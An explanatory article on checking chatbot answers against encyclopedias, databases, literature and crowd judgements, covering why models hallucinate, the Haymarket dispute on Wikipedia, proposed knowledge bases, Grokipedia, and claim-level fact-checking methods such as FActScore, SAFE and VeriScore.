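# Checking language model outputs against aggregated human knowledge

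## What does it mean to check a model against aggregated human knowledge?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Large ones run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Millions of people now ask these chatbots factual questions, and the answers sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong. One way to tell which are right is to check them against an aggregated human source, which is any record of many people's knowledge or judgement, such as an encyclopedia, a database, a research literature, a survey of experts or a forecast averaged over many forecasters. The checker breaks an answer into claims, each small enough to be true or false by itself, and looks up what the source has on each one.

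### Why fluent answers can be false

Pretraining fits a model to a huge body of text so that it predicts the next word. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that this optimizes plausibility and would lead to falsehoods even if the training text contained none. A model learns spelling because it follows recurring patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. In a simplified setting, they prove that a pretrained model's error rate on such arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur once, we should expect the model to give false dates for at least 20% of birthdays. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because those appear many times in the text.

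Developers use later stages of training to remove such errors. But they mostly judge models by accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. This measure scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so it rewards guessing. When Kalai and colleagues asked what PGGB stands for, ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". It stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain. Models also pick up falsehoods that people commonly believe. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites TruthfulQA, a test on which models reproduce these misconceptions. Such errors are harder to catch with human sources because some of the sources may contain them too.

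Some of these failures are becoming less common. UA.News' *Новые ИИ-модели почти перестали выдумывать академические ссылки* describes an analysis, not yet peer-reviewed, which found that newer models have almost stopped citing nonexistent academic papers. But Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the free ChatGPT model of 29 October 2026 made more factual errors than the version of three weeks earlier on all six of the company's measures. It still made fewer than the August model.

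### Five kinds of human source

The most familiar source is encyclopedia text, typically Wikipedia. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, its volunteer editors may add only what a reliable source has already published, even if they are sure of something else. They settle the wording among themselves by consensus. Under the consensus policy, an edit counts as agreed until somebody disputes or reverts it, and when a discussion about changing an article ends without agreement, the earlier wording usually stays. Consensus requires neither unanimity nor a vote. The wording of an article is therefore what the editors who cared enough to argue could accept at the time, and a sentence that nobody has examined closely may reflect very little agreement.

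A structured database stores knowledge as separate statements of the form item, property, value. Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister project, might hold "Illinois, capital, Springfield", ideally with a reference to where the information came from. This format makes statements easy to look up and compare, but it leaves out most of the surrounding argument. Whether two different values conflict depends on the property. A person has only one date of birth, so if two dates differ, at least one is wrong, but two different names in the cast of a film can both be correct.

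An entry in the research literature is one team's finding, made with a particular method in a particular sample or archive. A single paper is evidence about a claim but seldom settles it. Reviews pool the papers, and a meta-analysis also computes a weighted average of their results. A checker learns much more from a careful review that agrees with a model's claim than from a single paper that does.

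In an expert survey, researchers ask specialists the same question and report how many of those who replied chose each answer. The counts depend on who was asked, who replied and how the question was worded. Some surveys let the experts influence each other in a controlled way. In *Cognition and Collective Intelligence*, Steyvers and Miller describe the Delphi method, in which specialists answer separately, see one another's responses and revise their own before the organizers combine the answers.

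Crowd votes and forecasts need no specialists. If many people guess the number of marbles in a jar, the average is often better than most of the guesses, because independent errors cancel. Averaging does not remove a bias that everybody shares. For future events, the crowd's output is usually a probability, either an average of individual forecasts or the price on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if the event happens. This makes checking harder, because a 70% forecast of an election win neither supports nor contradicts the claim that the candidate will win, though it does conflict with the claim that she is certain to win.

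### Support, acceptance and truth

People who check claims against sources often confuse three questions: whether a source supports the claim, whether most informed people accept it, and whether it is true.

A source supports a claim when some passage in it, if correct, makes the claim correct. A reader can check this from the text alone, but the claim may still be false if the passage is wrong. Whether a claim is accepted depends on the group and the time, so both must be stated. Steyvers and Miller discuss the question of whether Chicago is the capital of Illinois. Most respondents may well say yes because they have heard of Chicago, but the capital is Springfield, so a widely accepted claim can also be false. A poll of Illinois legislators would give a rather different result from a poll of the general public. The choice of group matters even among people who take evidence seriously. For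 example, the forum LessWrong has a list of positions that are consensus among its members but not among scientists.

The questions usually have the same answer, so they are easy to confuse. They had different answers in one well-documented case, which concerns the Haymarket affair of 1886, when somebody threw a bomb during an anarchist rally in Chicago and a court condemned seven men. In 2009 Wikipedia's article stated that the prosecution had offered no evidence connecting any of the defendants with the bombing. The historian Timothy Messer-Kruse, who had spent years studying the trial, deleted the line, and other editors restored it within minutes. He gives his reasons for the deletion in *The “Undue Weight” of Truth on Wikipedia* (Messer-Kruse, 2012). The court heard 118 witnesses, many of whom described secret meetings and bomb-making. Chemists testified that the metal of a bomb from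 one anarchist's home resembled that of a piece of shrapnel from a dead policeman's body. One defendant's lawyers conceded that he had spent the afternoon before the rally building bombs.

The editors did not try to rebut any of this. They replied that most published sources took the other view and that an article must give majority views more weight. One of them explained that if every historian but one wrote that the sky was green in 1888, Wikipedia would have to report it that way and mention the dissenter. Messer-Kruse concedes that he was outnumbered, since scholars had been repeating the same ideas for over a century and the last published bibliography on the affair listed 1,530 titles.

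In 2009 the encyclopedia supported the claim, and most historians who had written on the trial apparently accepted it, but if Messer-Kruse reads the record correctly, it was false. The account is his own, which calls for some caution, but sworn testimony of the kind he cites is enough to refute a claim that *no* evidence existed. The editors partly conceded by changing the wording to "credible evidence", which made the claim a judgement about the quality of the testimony, on which historians can reasonably differ. He published his essay in February 2012, and according to Bowling Green State University's *Wikipedia experience sparks national debate* (2012), the line had gone from the article by the end of that month. The article had changed in about two weeks, though the facts of the trial had not, and it is hard to believe that historians had changed their minds so quickly.

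The editors' rule is still reasonable. Volunteers cannot re-examine every historical dispute, and letting self-declared experts overrule the literature would admit many cranks along with the occasional Messer-Kruse. The policy page once stated the principle as "verifiability, not truth", a slogan some Wikipedians think goes too far. The Wikipedia essay *Verifiable but not false* treats faithfulness to sources as only one of several levels of truth and says editors should also keep out known falsehoods. The rule creates a problem for anyone checking a language model against Wikipedia. In 2009, such a check would have passed a model that repeated the "no evidence" line and failed one that described the chemists' testimony as evidence against a defendant.

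### One answer, four claims

A source can support a claim, contradict it, or not cover it, meaning that nothing in the source settles the claim. Suppose a chatbot gives this invented answer: "The Haymarket bomb exploded at an anarchist rally in Chicago. At the trial, the court heard about fifty witnesses. The jury deliberated for three hours. The prosecution had no evidence tying any defendant to the bombing." A checker has two sources, Messer-Kruse's essay and the Wikipedia sentence as it stood in 2009.

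| Claim | What the two sources contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The bomb exploded at an anarchist rally in Chicago | The essay gives the same place and occasion | Supported |
| The court heard about fifty witnesses | The essay gives 118 | Contradicted |
| The jury deliberated for three hours | Neither source mentions the deliberations | Not covered |
| The prosecution had no evidence tying any defendant to the bombing | The Wikipedia sentence agrees; the essay lists such evidence | Disputed: supported by one, contradicted by the other |

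The claim about the jury may be true. "Not covered" means that the two sources don't address it, and a fuller history of the trial might. A checker who counts such claims as contradicted will penalize a model for every correct detail the sources leave out.

A checker can find a claim "disputed" only when two sources lead to opposite verdicts. A single source can lead only to one of the other three verdicts. With the essay alone, one of the answer's four claims is supported. If the Wikipedia sentence decides the last claim instead, two are supported, although the answer hasn't changed. The score therefore depends on the source as well as the answer. The model could also have avoided the problem by writing "historians have long maintained that the prosecution had no evidence, but Messer-Kruse disagrees". That would have been a different claim, about what historians think, and the essay would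 have supported it.

Sources also go out of date. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reported that on 15 September 2026 DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. An encyclopedia copy saved that June would have supported the outdated answer.

### Checking in both directions

The prime-minister error was found by checking source against model, which means using human knowledge to test a model's output. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and compared the replies with its own benchmark answers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the models were accurate on many of the questions but repeatedly presented stale information as current. Such a check can also show where an error came from. When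 asked how many migrants had reached Britain by small boat in the first half of 2026, Gemini on one day answered 12,210. According to TRT Haber, the fact-checkers worked out that the model had taken the total up to and including 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals. The subtraction was correct, but the result still included the people who landed on 1 August.

Language models can also be used to check the human record. Adam and Kliegr (2024), in *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs*, built a workflow in which a language model verifies statements in Wikidata. Tsaneva (2025) tested language models as checkers on a database of 41 million statements about computer science. Adding the models raised precision, the share of accepted statements that are correct, by 12%. But the models also rejected correct statements, and the F1 score, which balances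 precision against the share of correct statements kept, fell by 5%. A hybrid that also sent some of the work to people did best, raising the F1 score by 5% with little human effort. The LessWrong series *Crowdsourced knowledge base* proposes a single shared store of knowledge to make both people and AI systems more intelligent. In principle, such a store could be used to check models and could also be checked by them.

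Developers train language models on enormous collections of public text, which include many of the encyclopedias, papers and web pages that a checker would consult, so a model that agrees with a source may only be repeating it. This overlap can also make a model less reliable as a checker. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) summarizes earlier research which found that a model judging whether a passage supports a statement may ignore the passage and rely on whether the statement appeared in its training text.

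## What schemes have been proposed for models and human knowledge to correct each other?

Dariusz Dacko, who wrote the LessWrong series on a crowdsourced knowledge base, described his plan in posts from 2018 and 2023. Users would vote answers up or down, as they do on question-and-answer websites such as Quora and Stack Overflow, but the item, property, value format of a structured database would replace free-form questions. For example, to record a laptop's screen resolution, a user would open the entry "HP ProBook 430 G1 > Screen > Resolution" and type "1366×768".

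### How Dacko's knowledge base would work

Users vote for or against each statement, and an algorithm converts the votes into a probability that the statement is correct. Some questions have several correct answers. For example, a manufacturer may sell one laptop model with different screens, and software would treat two correct screen resolutions as a contradiction. To prevent this, contributors can mark how widely a statement applies. Marking an answer "some" means other answers may also be correct, while "all" rules them out. The default, "commonsense all", tolerates exceptions, so "a passenger car has four wheels" counts as true even though a few cars have three. Contributors can also add a limit in brackets, such as "sold in Europe".

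Votes from credible users count for more. Users gain credibility by voting for statements that turn out to be correct or against statements that turn out to be wrong, and lose it by doing the opposite. Dacko compares this to HITS, an algorithm for ranking web pages. HITS gives each page two scores. Its authority score is the sum of the hub scores of the pages that link to it, and its hub score is the sum of the authority scores of the pages it links to. Since each score depends on the other, the algorithm starts with equal scores and recalculates them until their proportions settle. In Dacko's base, users correspond to hubs and statements to authorities.

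Anyone who votes against the prevailing answer should give an argument, preferably as another statement in the base. Other users can then vote on the argument and attach their own arguments to it. In Dacko's example, three users, George, James and Harry, disagree about the laptop's screen. Harry has found a manufacturer's web page that lists only 1920×1080 screens, and his argument is the statement that this page describes the laptop.

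| Event | Credibility of "1366×768" | Credibility of Harry's argument |
|---|---|---|
| George and James, both credible, vote for the answer | 99% | Not yet entered |
| Harry votes against it and enters his argument | 60% | Not given |
| George notices that the page describes another model and votes against the argument | 75% | 55% |
| Harry sees his mistake and votes against his own argument | 99% | 0% |

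George looks at the page only because the system notifies the people concerned after each vote. By the end, every statement has returned to its original state, but Harry has lost some credibility.

The percentages are illustrative. Dacko gives no formula for them, and HITS alone would not produce them, because it ranks items and does not compute probabilities. The example ends well only because Harry concedes. If he had insisted that the page was about the right laptop, the correct answer would have stayed at 75%, well below its level before his mistake.

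Developers could train language models on the base, or a model could look up statements in it when it lacked the knowledge to answer a question. A model would also add facts that it found while answering people's questions. People and other models would vote on these facts, and the contributing model's credibility would rise or fall as a person's does. Dacko thinks this would make AI safer, since people could read everything that the models had contributed. In *Knowledge Base 7* he adds that the base should hold knowledge too specific for any encyclopedia, such as facts about one person's car. Checkers would then get the verdict "not covered" less often.

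### Would the votes lead to the truth?

Dacko's central hypothesis is that truth is an "attractor" in this system, a state the system moves toward by itself, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. He took the word from a 2012 talk in Sydney, where the investor Jaan Tallinn doubted that a mass of connected people and computers would become intelligent without something to steer it. Dacko defines truth as whatever the algorithm gives 100% credibility. In *Knowledge Base 6* he connects this definition to the consensus theory of truth, which equates truth with what a specified group agrees on, or would agree on under ideal conditions.

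This definition makes the hypothesis weaker than it sounds, because a popular falsehood could end up with the highest score. Suppose three careless users vote for the same two false statements, two careful users vote for the same two true ones, and we apply plain HITS with every score starting at 1. In the first round, each false statement scores 3 and each true one scores 2. The careless users then have hub scores of 6 and the careful ones 4, so in the second round each false statement scores 18 and each true one 8. The ratio grows by half in every round, and after ten rounds the false statements score almost 58 times as high as the true ones. Dacko's arguments and votes against statements might prevent this, but the scoring rule gives users higher scores for agreeing with a large group, whether or not the group is right.

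Dacko believes the only way to test the hypothesis is to build the entire system, and he asks readers to build it or prove him wrong. The test would not need to be so large, because a simulation with invented users could expose failures like this one.

Richardson and Domingos tested a similar plan on a small scale in 2003, in *Building Large Knowledge Bases by Mass Collaboration*. They also wanted thousands of volunteers to contribute and expected the contributions to conflict. Their system combines the conflicting contributions by probabilistic reasoning and uses machine learning to estimate the quality of each. They tried it on synthetic knowledge bases and in a pilot study on fixing printers. Printer advice suits such a system well because it is easier to test than most disputed claims, since the printer either works afterwards or it doesn't.

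Readers of Dacko's posts raised two objections, one of which was a commenter's worry about fake accounts. Somebody could create many accounts, gain credibility by voting correctly on dull topics, and then use it to influence contested ones, for example during an election. Dacko replied that the base would be worth having if it were useful in 99% of cases, and that the remaining 1% could wait until the base was popular enough to attract such attacks. He also suggested checking users' identities with the electronic identity cards that most European Union countries issue. The commenter thought this was a good but intrusive remedy. It would stop one person from running many accounts, but a group of real people could still gain credibility by voting on topics like laptop screens and use it during an election. Scoring credibility separately for each topic would help, though each score would then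 be based on fewer votes.

The other objection was that contested topics may be unknowable, because public knowledge about a topic stops being reliable as soon as people start fighting over it. The commenter who raised this suggested publishing the full chain of inferences so that anyone could find the faulty step. But a propagandist could also use the chain to see exactly which facts to fake. Dacko's 99% answer does not help much here, since people most need a trustworthy source on contested topics.

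In Dacko's scheme, the algorithm settles disputes by weighing votes. His posts contain a design and screen mock-ups but no working system.

### Tracing claims to their sources

A vote tells a reader what users believe but not necessarily why. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes to show the reasons first. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a tool for "provenance tracing", which would let a reader follow any claim back to the evidence behind it. It would work in five steps:

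1. Software breaks a document into single claims. It tags each claim with its context, and records whether the claim is new or borrowed and whether it is a matter of fact or opinion.
2. It follows the citations for each claim, then the citations in the cited works, and so builds a tree that leads back to the original data. Where an author cites nothing, it estimates the likely source.
3. An algorithm scores the claim's reliability from the quality of the sources at each level. It looks for circular citations and for groups of authors who cite one another too freely, and it adjusts for known conflicts of interest.
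4. Public databases store the assessments along with their earlier versions. People can endorse or object to any single link in the tree.
5. A reader taps a claim and sees the tree, or a one-screen summary of why the claim seems reliable or contested. Other programs can use the same data.

Such a tree would have helped in the Haymarket dispute. If many of the books that Wikipedia's editors counted against Messer-Kruse merely repeated a few early accounts, the tree would have shown this, and readers could have gone to the trial record instead. They could still have disagreed about how much the testimony proved.

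Tracing a chatbot's answer to its sources is harder. If the model searched for documents before answering, the software can start from those documents. If it answered from memory, there may be nothing to trace. Forethought suggests treating such an answer as a weak source, which would give developers a reason to build models that cite their evidence.

Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle, but it warns that errors accumulate when models work on the output of other models. If a model identifies each link correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it will get every link right in 77% of five-link chains and 60% of ten-link chains. The system would also be expensive to run on everything, and it would be most useful at a large scale, so the first users would gain little. Forethought therefore suggests starting with parts that are useful on their own, such as a program that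 splits text into claims or a version of Wikipedia re-indexed by evidence.

Assessing reliability takes more judgement than recording citations, and Forethought does not appoint anyone to make the final judgement. A companion sketch describes a tool that would score public figures on whether their factual claims agree with primary sources, whether their predictions came true and whether they kept their promises. For controversial subjects, it tentatively suggests letting users choose which sources to trust, or marking the subject as controversial. If users choose their own sources, two of them could get different verdicts on the same claim, so anyone who used the tool to check a model would have to report which sources they chose. Forethought mentions early prototypes of the scoring tool, but full provenance tracing was still a sketch in December 2025.

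*Large Knowledge Models*, an essay last updated in July 2025, proposes a store that machines could search more easily. It would hold knowledge as embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), with sources attached to each item. Developers could correct an item without retraining a model. The essay predicts several competing stores and proposes that they record what people claim to know, with the evidence and the controversies, without deciding what is true. The drawback is that people can't read embeddings and would depend on a language model to put the contents into words, whereas they could inspect Dacko's base directly.

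A more recent proposal on LessWrong describes an imagined "magic encyclopedia". AI systems would research any topic on demand and link every claim to the people who made it, the context and their evidence. Competing views would appear side by side. Because nobody could read all of this, other tools would group similar points, summarize them and pick out those most relevant to the reader. The author argues that a determined person can already do such research by hand, but that the work is exhausting and the results often go unpublished. Wikipedia does some of this work, but with delays, biases and large gaps on new questions.

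The encyclopedia would leave disputes to its readers, so it wouldn't need an official arbiter of truth. It would still require judgement, because selecting the most relevant points means deciding how much space to give a lone historian compared with a century of books. A commenter asked whether people want such an encyclopedia. The author replied that most new tools fail and that he would settle for an audience of people who already look for well-sourced research. The encyclopedia does not exist yet, but the organization FLF has launched a competition for the best methods of building AI-assisted knowledge bases.

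### Standards for what models may assert

In 2021 Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed regulating the statements that AI systems make. They prefer requiring systems to be truthful, meaning that they assert only what is true, to requiring them to be honest, meaning that they assert only what they believe. This is partly because truthfulness can be checked without working out what a model "believes". An honesty rule would also let a developer profit from a model that sincerely believed convenient falsehoods.

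No system can be right every time, so the proposed standard forbids only "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false. The standard would rise as the systems improved. If Messer-Kruse is right, a model that repeated Wikipedia's "no evidence" line about the Haymarket trial would have asserted a falsehood, but perhaps not a negligent one, because nearly every published source agreed with it. The same statement would be more likely to count as negligent if the model had been given the trial testimony.

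Evans and colleagues think society can hold AI systems to a higher standard of truthfulness than people, because protecting a machine's freedom to lie matters less than protecting a person's, and checking a machine's statements could cost much less. They propose certification bodies, which would assess whether a system is reliably truthful, and adjudication bodies, which would rule on statements that someone has challenged. Industry could set these up, or governments could require them.

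Because the adjudicators would settle disputes, political interests would have a reason to capture them. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this danger and the danger that official rulings would keep public opinion from changing. They recommend that adjudicators not bind themselves tightly to precedent and that AI systems remain free to propose unconventional theories. One reader suggested that where the adjudicators cannot settle a question, they should penalize only overconfident answers. For example, they would penalize a flat statement that high minimum wages do not reduce employment, but not a hedged one that mentioned the disagreement. Another reader objected that people also disagree about which questions are controversial. That seems right to me about most political disputes, and it means adjudicators would need a rule for deciding when a hedge is necessary.

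The 2021 paper only proposed designs for these bodies. Full Fact does a small part of what they would do by testing chatbots daily, but it cannot make a developer fix an error.

### An encyclopedia that a model rewrites

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model Grok, on 27 October 2025. Musk promised "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth", and Observador's *Elon Musk lança Grokipedia, plataforma criada com IA concorrente da Wikipédia* (2025) reproduces a post in which he called the goal a comprehensive, open-source collection of all knowledge. He also wanted Grokipedia to be free of what he considered Wikipedia's left-wing bias.

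According to Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Musk said that programmers told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete". *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) explains that Grok also chooses the citations. Readers can suggest corrections but cannot edit, so Grok and its owner settle disputes. Espinosa Wang (2026), in *Musk declara guerra à Wikipédia e lança rival baseada em IA*, found no public guidelines for how the company reviews suggestions.

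Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, compared 883,858 articles, almost all of the first version of Grokipedia, with Wikipedia. They split each article into overlapping passages, converted these into embeddings and measured how closely they matched. About 56% of the articles carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia, and these had an average similarity of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. The rest averaged 0.77. These scores measure similarity of content rather than the share of words copied, and two passages that differ only in a date would score as nearly identical. But Grok clearly copied some text outright. The article on an Indian power station lacks the notice but repeats Wikipedia's grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996".

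The citations changed more than the text. Sources that Wikipedia's editors rate as generally reliable make up 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7% of Grokipedia's. Generally unreliable sources make up 2.9% and 5.4%. Wikipedia is expected to do better by its own editors' ratings, and Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, though he did this study independently. But Wikipedia also does better on an outside set of ratings, with 27.4% of its citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's going to websites in the upper part of the scale.

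*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) tested the second version for political bias. Four language models rated the neutrality of articles on 1,394 politicians who appear in both encyclopedias. They rated 39% of the Grokipedia articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of the Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia particularly favoured politicians on the economic right, while Wikipedia favoured socially liberal ones. Even Grok rated Grokipedia as slightly less neutral than Wikipedia. The ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages because the models had very different thresholds. DeepSeek rated 86.9% of all articles as neutral, while Claude rated only 25% as neutral.

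Neither study counted factual errors. Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, counted them in the encyclopedia articles about himself. He found 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article and none in Wikipedia's 700-word one. In a second Grokipedia article, Grok had merged his life with that of a baseball player of the same name. This is a tiny sample, and Adair also credits Grok with finding details in obscure online sources that Wikipedia lacks. The errors would matter less if readers could get them corrected, but for months they could not. 杨 (2026), in *马斯克的 AI 百科 Grokipedia 已三个多月无更新*, relays a count by the website Lawfare, which examined 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages and found that the company had not accepted or rejected any of them in three months. By then Grokipedia held over six million articles.

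Reviews resumed in September 2026. Mynet's *Grokipedia aylar sonra yeniden harekete geçti* reports that Grok was rechecking the sources of many articles and had accepted a test suggestion from The Verge to add a video game's release date. A release date is easy to confirm, so suggestions about politicians would be a much harder test of the process.

Other chatbots may spread Grokipedia's errors further. Vlahos and colleagues point to reports of language models citing it and note that developers may train future models on it. A chatbot that cites Grokipedia appears to have checked its answer against an encyclopedia, when it has only checked it against another language model's output. People who check claims can also be misled. Much of Grokipedia's text comes from Wikipedia, so a checker who finds the same claim in both may count one source twice. Following the citations will rarely reveal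 the mistake, because Triedman and Mantzarlis found that only about one in 100,000 of Grokipedia's citations leads to Wikipedia or its sister projects.

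## How is a model's answer compared with a source, step by step?

The similarity scores that Triedman and Mantzarlis calculated for Grokipedia would not reveal a single wrong date. To find such an error, a checker has to split the answer into individual claims and look up each one.

Most automatic checkers compare an answer with a source in five steps. They split the answer into claims, rewrite each claim so that it makes sense by itself, retrieve passages that bear on it, decide whether those passages support it, and combine the verdicts into a score. Language models usually do the splitting, rewriting and deciding, so the checker can add its own mistakes at every step.

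### From biographies to web search

Most later methods build on the one Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced in *FActScore*. They asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based Perplexity AI to write biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. Human annotators divided each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and other annotators checked each fact against English Wikipedia. The average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 atomic facts. In 40% of its sentences, Wikipedia supported some of the facts but not others, so a single verdict on the whole sentence would have been partly wrong.

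A system's FActScore is the share of checked claims in each answer that the source supports, averaged over its answers. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity AI 71.5%. Those systems are long outdated, but their errors followed two patterns. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for people often mentioned in training text to 16% for the most obscure people. All three systems were also less accurate towards the end of a biography than at the beginning, which a test with short answers would miss.

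The score depends on three assumptions: that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim is equally important, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these assumptions. Claims about the Haymarket trial would not meet them, at least once a checker added Messer-Kruse's essay to the source.

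Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. In 2024 Wei and colleagues released SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which searches Google instead of Wikipedia for evidence and can therefore check answers on many more subjects. But *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) points out that Wei and colleagues tested SAFE only on FActScore's biographies. The method it introduces, VeriScore, also uses Google but checks only claims that evidence could plausibly prove or disprove.

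### Splitting and rewriting

SAFE took its instructions for splitting text into claims from FActScore, where they worked well on biographies, which consist mostly of plain facts. On other text, they produced claims such as "3.2 is a number" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". They also split text too finely. Song and colleagues found that SAFE had extracted four overlapping claims about Longwood House: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world.

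Splitting like this can greatly change a score. Suppose an answer consists of the Longwood House statement, which the source supports, and one false statement. If each counts as one claim, the answer's precision is 50%. If the first is split into four claims, precision rises to 80%, though the answer contains the same information.

VeriScore's instructions define a verifiable claim as a single event or state, with any details of time and place needed to identify it. They tell the model to skip advice, opinions and fiction. Three people compared the claims the two methods extracted from the same texts and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. The instructions seem to separate facts from fiction fairly well, since the model extracted about two claims per sentence from biographies but only three per hundred sentences from short stories.

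Some statements lose their meaning when split. Song and colleagues give the example of the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A source might confirm both the victory and the reputation without giving evidence that one strengthened the other. Keeping the statement whole preserves its meaning, but then the checker needs evidence of the connection, which is harder to find.

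A claim split from an answer also has to make sense outside its paragraph. FActScore extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. This works if the checker already has Flaherty's page, but it is useless as a search query because "His" doesn't identify him. SAFE has a model revise each claim to replace vague references, then check whether the claim is relevant to the question. These two steps are slow, and Song and colleagues found that the relevance check also threw out claims worth verifying. VeriScore resolves the references while splitting the answer, by showing the model up to three sentences before the current one and one after it.

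Replacing a pronoun with a name may not be enough to identify the person. This invented answer is modelled on Grok's mistake about Bill Adair: "Bill Adair founded PolitiFact. He also played professional baseball." If the checker rewrites the second sentence as "Bill Adair played professional baseball", the claim is true of a different Bill Adair. "Bill Adair, the founder of PolitiFact, played professional baseball" identifies the right man, but it recombines two facts that the checker had separated. A model that adds such details may also add wrong ones, and the checker would then judge a claim that the answer never made.

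*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid these problems by splitting a sentence only when necessary. A model lists the entities in the sentence and links each pair that the sentence connects by a checkable fact. If every entity is connected to the rest by a chain of at most three links, a model judges the whole sentence at once. Otherwise it judges the links one by one, still with the full sentence in view. It writes new claims and searches again only for links that the first search left unsettled. Wang and colleagues report that the method did better on average than the others they tested, including SAFE and VeriScore.

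A stronger judging model can handle longer claims, so the best way to split an answer may also depend on the judge. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) therefore requires claims to suit the model that will judge them.

### Finding the evidence

Retrieval was easy for FActScore because Min and colleagues knew whose biography they were checking and could supply the right Wikipedia page. A checker of ordinary chatbot answers has to find the page first. *FactBench* (2024) ran FActScore on such answers, using software to pick the five closest Wikipedia topics for each claim. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes a similar search that finds five pages and then selects the five most useful passages.

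At this step, the checker can retrieve a page about a different person with the same name. A search for "Bill Adair played professional baseball" should find the baseball player's page, which supports the claim. If the model's answer was about the Bill Adair who founded PolitiFact, the checker then passes a false statement, and a reader who sees only the verdict and the quoted passage won't notice the error. To catch it, the checker would have to confirm that the answer and the page are about the same person.

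Web search covers more subjects, but the evidence it returns is often thin. VeriScore uses the claim itself as the query and keeps the titles and short extracts of up to ten results. Human annotators found that the first result confirmed or refuted a claim in 35.6% of cases, and the last in only 13.3%. Extracts are especially weak on claims that join two facts. Song and colleagues give the example "Japanese people encountered tigers in the form of stuffed animals before the Meiji era". No extract mentioned both the stuffed tigers and the period, so VeriScore counted the claim as unsupported, though a historian might have been able to settle it from several books.

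Checking claims against Wikipedia sometimes gives similar results to checking them against the web. *FactAlign* (2024) ran SAFE on Wikipedia instead of Google to save money. The correlation between the two versions was 0.93 for the number of supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims, where 1 is the maximum. These figures slightly overstate the agreement, because a long answer tends to have more claims of both kinds in either version.

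Even when the web contains the answer, a model with a search tool may not use it well. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already assessed. Web search improved the results only moderately, although PolitiFact's verdicts were online. Either the searches missed the relevant pages or the models didn't follow them. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Verification*, trained a small model to tell these two failures apart, because the first requires another search and the second requires a new answer from the same evidence.

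### Judging the evidence

The checker now decides whether the passages support the claim, which is called an entailment judgement. Under VeriScore's rules, the evidence supports a claim only if it supports every part, and contradicts a claim if it contradicts any part. The claim is inconclusive if the evidence doesn't cover some part, or both supports and contradicts the same part.

Song and colleagues had people apply these rules to 320 claims from model answers. They found 55% supported and 2.8% contradicted. Another 40% were inconclusive because the search results left out some part of the claim, and for 2.2% the results conflicted. Because so few claims were contradicted, VeriScore merges everything except "supported" into one "unsupported" category. So if a model has a precision of 55% on this measure, most of the other 45% of its claims are ones the search results didn't fully cover,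 rather than false ones.

FActScore has the same ambiguity. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims from Perplexity AI that annotators had marked as unsupported. Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. Another seven were missing from pages where the annotators expected to find them. For instance, one biography listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among Julia Faye's notable films, but neither her page nor the film's mentions the connection. That omission is decent evidence against a notable role. Another of the seven claims was that an actor had donated to charity. Its absence is much weaker evidence, because Wikipedia leaves out many donations. Three of the 30 verdicts were annotator mistakes.

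When a model does the judging, its mistakes tend to favour the answer. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than the other model that Min and colleagues tried, but most of its errors consisted of marking unsupported claims as supported. Newer judges still do this. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, compared several methods on a set of answers that people had annotated:

| Method | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims passed | Macro-F1 |
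|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 65.6% | 62.1 |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 47.4% | 64.6 |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50.3% | 60.9 |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 48.1% | 69.3 |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36.3% | 65.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 42.1% | 72.2 |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 35.9% | 74.1 |

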